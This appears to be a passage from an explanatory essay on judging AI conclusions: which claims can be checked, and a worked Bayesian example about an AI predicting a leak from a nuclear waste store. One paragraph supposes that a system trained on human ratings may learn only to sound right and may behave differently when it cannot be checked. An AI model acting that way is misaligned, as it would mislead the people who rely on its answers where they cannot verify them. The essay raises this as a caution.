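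and the effect is now 3.1 standard errors from zero, up from 2.7 in the first study alone. In the training data, 39 per cent of studies replicated according to the teams' judgement and 68 per cent when researchers combined the old and new data. Combining has its own weakness, because original studies tend to exaggerate. Neither measure is right for every purpose, so Lee recommends that scientists keep debating what each tool is for and whether it is reliable for that use.

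The same mistake is easy to make with AI conclusions. A reader may take the words "checked in Lean" to cover a paper's main theorem when the code proves only a corollary. An AI reviewer that is good at finding faulty citations may get a reputation for finding errors in general. Users should ask whether a score measured what they need to know.

### Which AI conclusions meet the conditions

Proofs, counterexamples and working code meet the conditions best. Much of the checking is automatic, so a shortage of experts matters less.

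Short-term forecasts are almost as good. A flood forecaster can compare a system's predictions with river levels every week, and within a year will know how often the river rose as high as predicted. The forecaster will know less about rare floods, because a year may not contain any. A forecast for 2100 doesn't meet the conditions, because nobody can test it in time.

Patterns in data vary more in how easily they can be checked. Doctors can look for a supposed warning sign of heart failure in other hospitals' records, if someone has the time and money. But if a system found its pattern in the only surviving records of an event, there may be no independent data to check it against.

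When a judgement has no agreed test, the practices apply only to its factual parts. If a system advises a hospital to stop offering a treatment, doctors can check its claims about survival and side effects. But they cannot measure how many months of life are worth a given amount of pain, and a system's success in forecasting floods is no reason to defer to it on that question.

### A surprising claim that nobody can test

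Suppose people have checked an AI system's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found 950 of them right. Engineers then ask it about a planned underground store for nuclear waste, which geologists expect to stay sealed for 100,000 years. The system predicts a leak within 10,000 years. Nobody can wait to find out, and existing measurements of the rock don't settle the question.

The chance that the store will leak depends on how likely a leak was before the system made its claim, as well as on the system's record. Suppose the geologists had good reason to put the chance at 1 per cent. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time whichever answer is true, its claim multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99, which is a probability of about 16 per cent rather than 95, so a leak is much more likely than the geologists thought but still improbable.

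The system's record on surprising claims may also be worse than its overall record. Perhaps only 20 of the 1,000 answers surprised experts, and only eight of those were right. The system would then have been right on 40 per cent of the surprising answers, compared with 96 per cent of the rest. With only 20 cases, the true figure for surprising answers could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent.

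There is a further reason to doubt that the record carries over. Developers can train a system to be right only on questions where somebody can tell whether it is. On other questions, training on human ratings may simply teach it to sound right. A system that can tell when people are able to check its answers might also behave differently when they can't. Let q be the chance that the system is as reliable on untestable questions as on testable ones, and suppose that otherwise its answers are no better than a coin toss. Its claim then multiplies the odds by

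$$\frac{0.95\,q + 0.5\,(1-q)}{0.05\,q + 0.5\,(1-q)}$$

This is 19 if q is 1, but only about 9.5 if q is 0.9, which lowers the probability of a leak to about 9 per cent. A one in ten chance that the record doesn't carry over therefore halves the strength of the evidence. Adding another 10,000 easily checked questions to the record would hardly help, because it wouldn't show whether such questions resemble this one.

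To rely on the claim, the engineers would need evidence that the system answers similar questions correctly. Some natural uranium deposits have had millions of years to leak, and geologists could ask the system about deposits they have studied but not yet written about. If the system often gave surprising answers about those deposits and was usually right, its claim about the store would deserve much more weight. The engineers could also ask why the store would leak. If the answer was that water would reach it through a hidden fault, they could test part of the claim by looking for the fault.

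If none of this is possible, the claim can still justify cheap precautions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unexpected leak would cost $10 billion and abandoning a sound site would cost $5 billion. By the earlier rule for weighing the two errors, the engineers should abandon the site only if the probability of a leak is above 5/15, or 33 per cent. Stronger containers that would hold the waste even if the rock failed might cost $100 million, and would be worth buying if the probability is above about 1 per cent. At a probability of 9 per cent, the engineers should keep the site and buy the containers.
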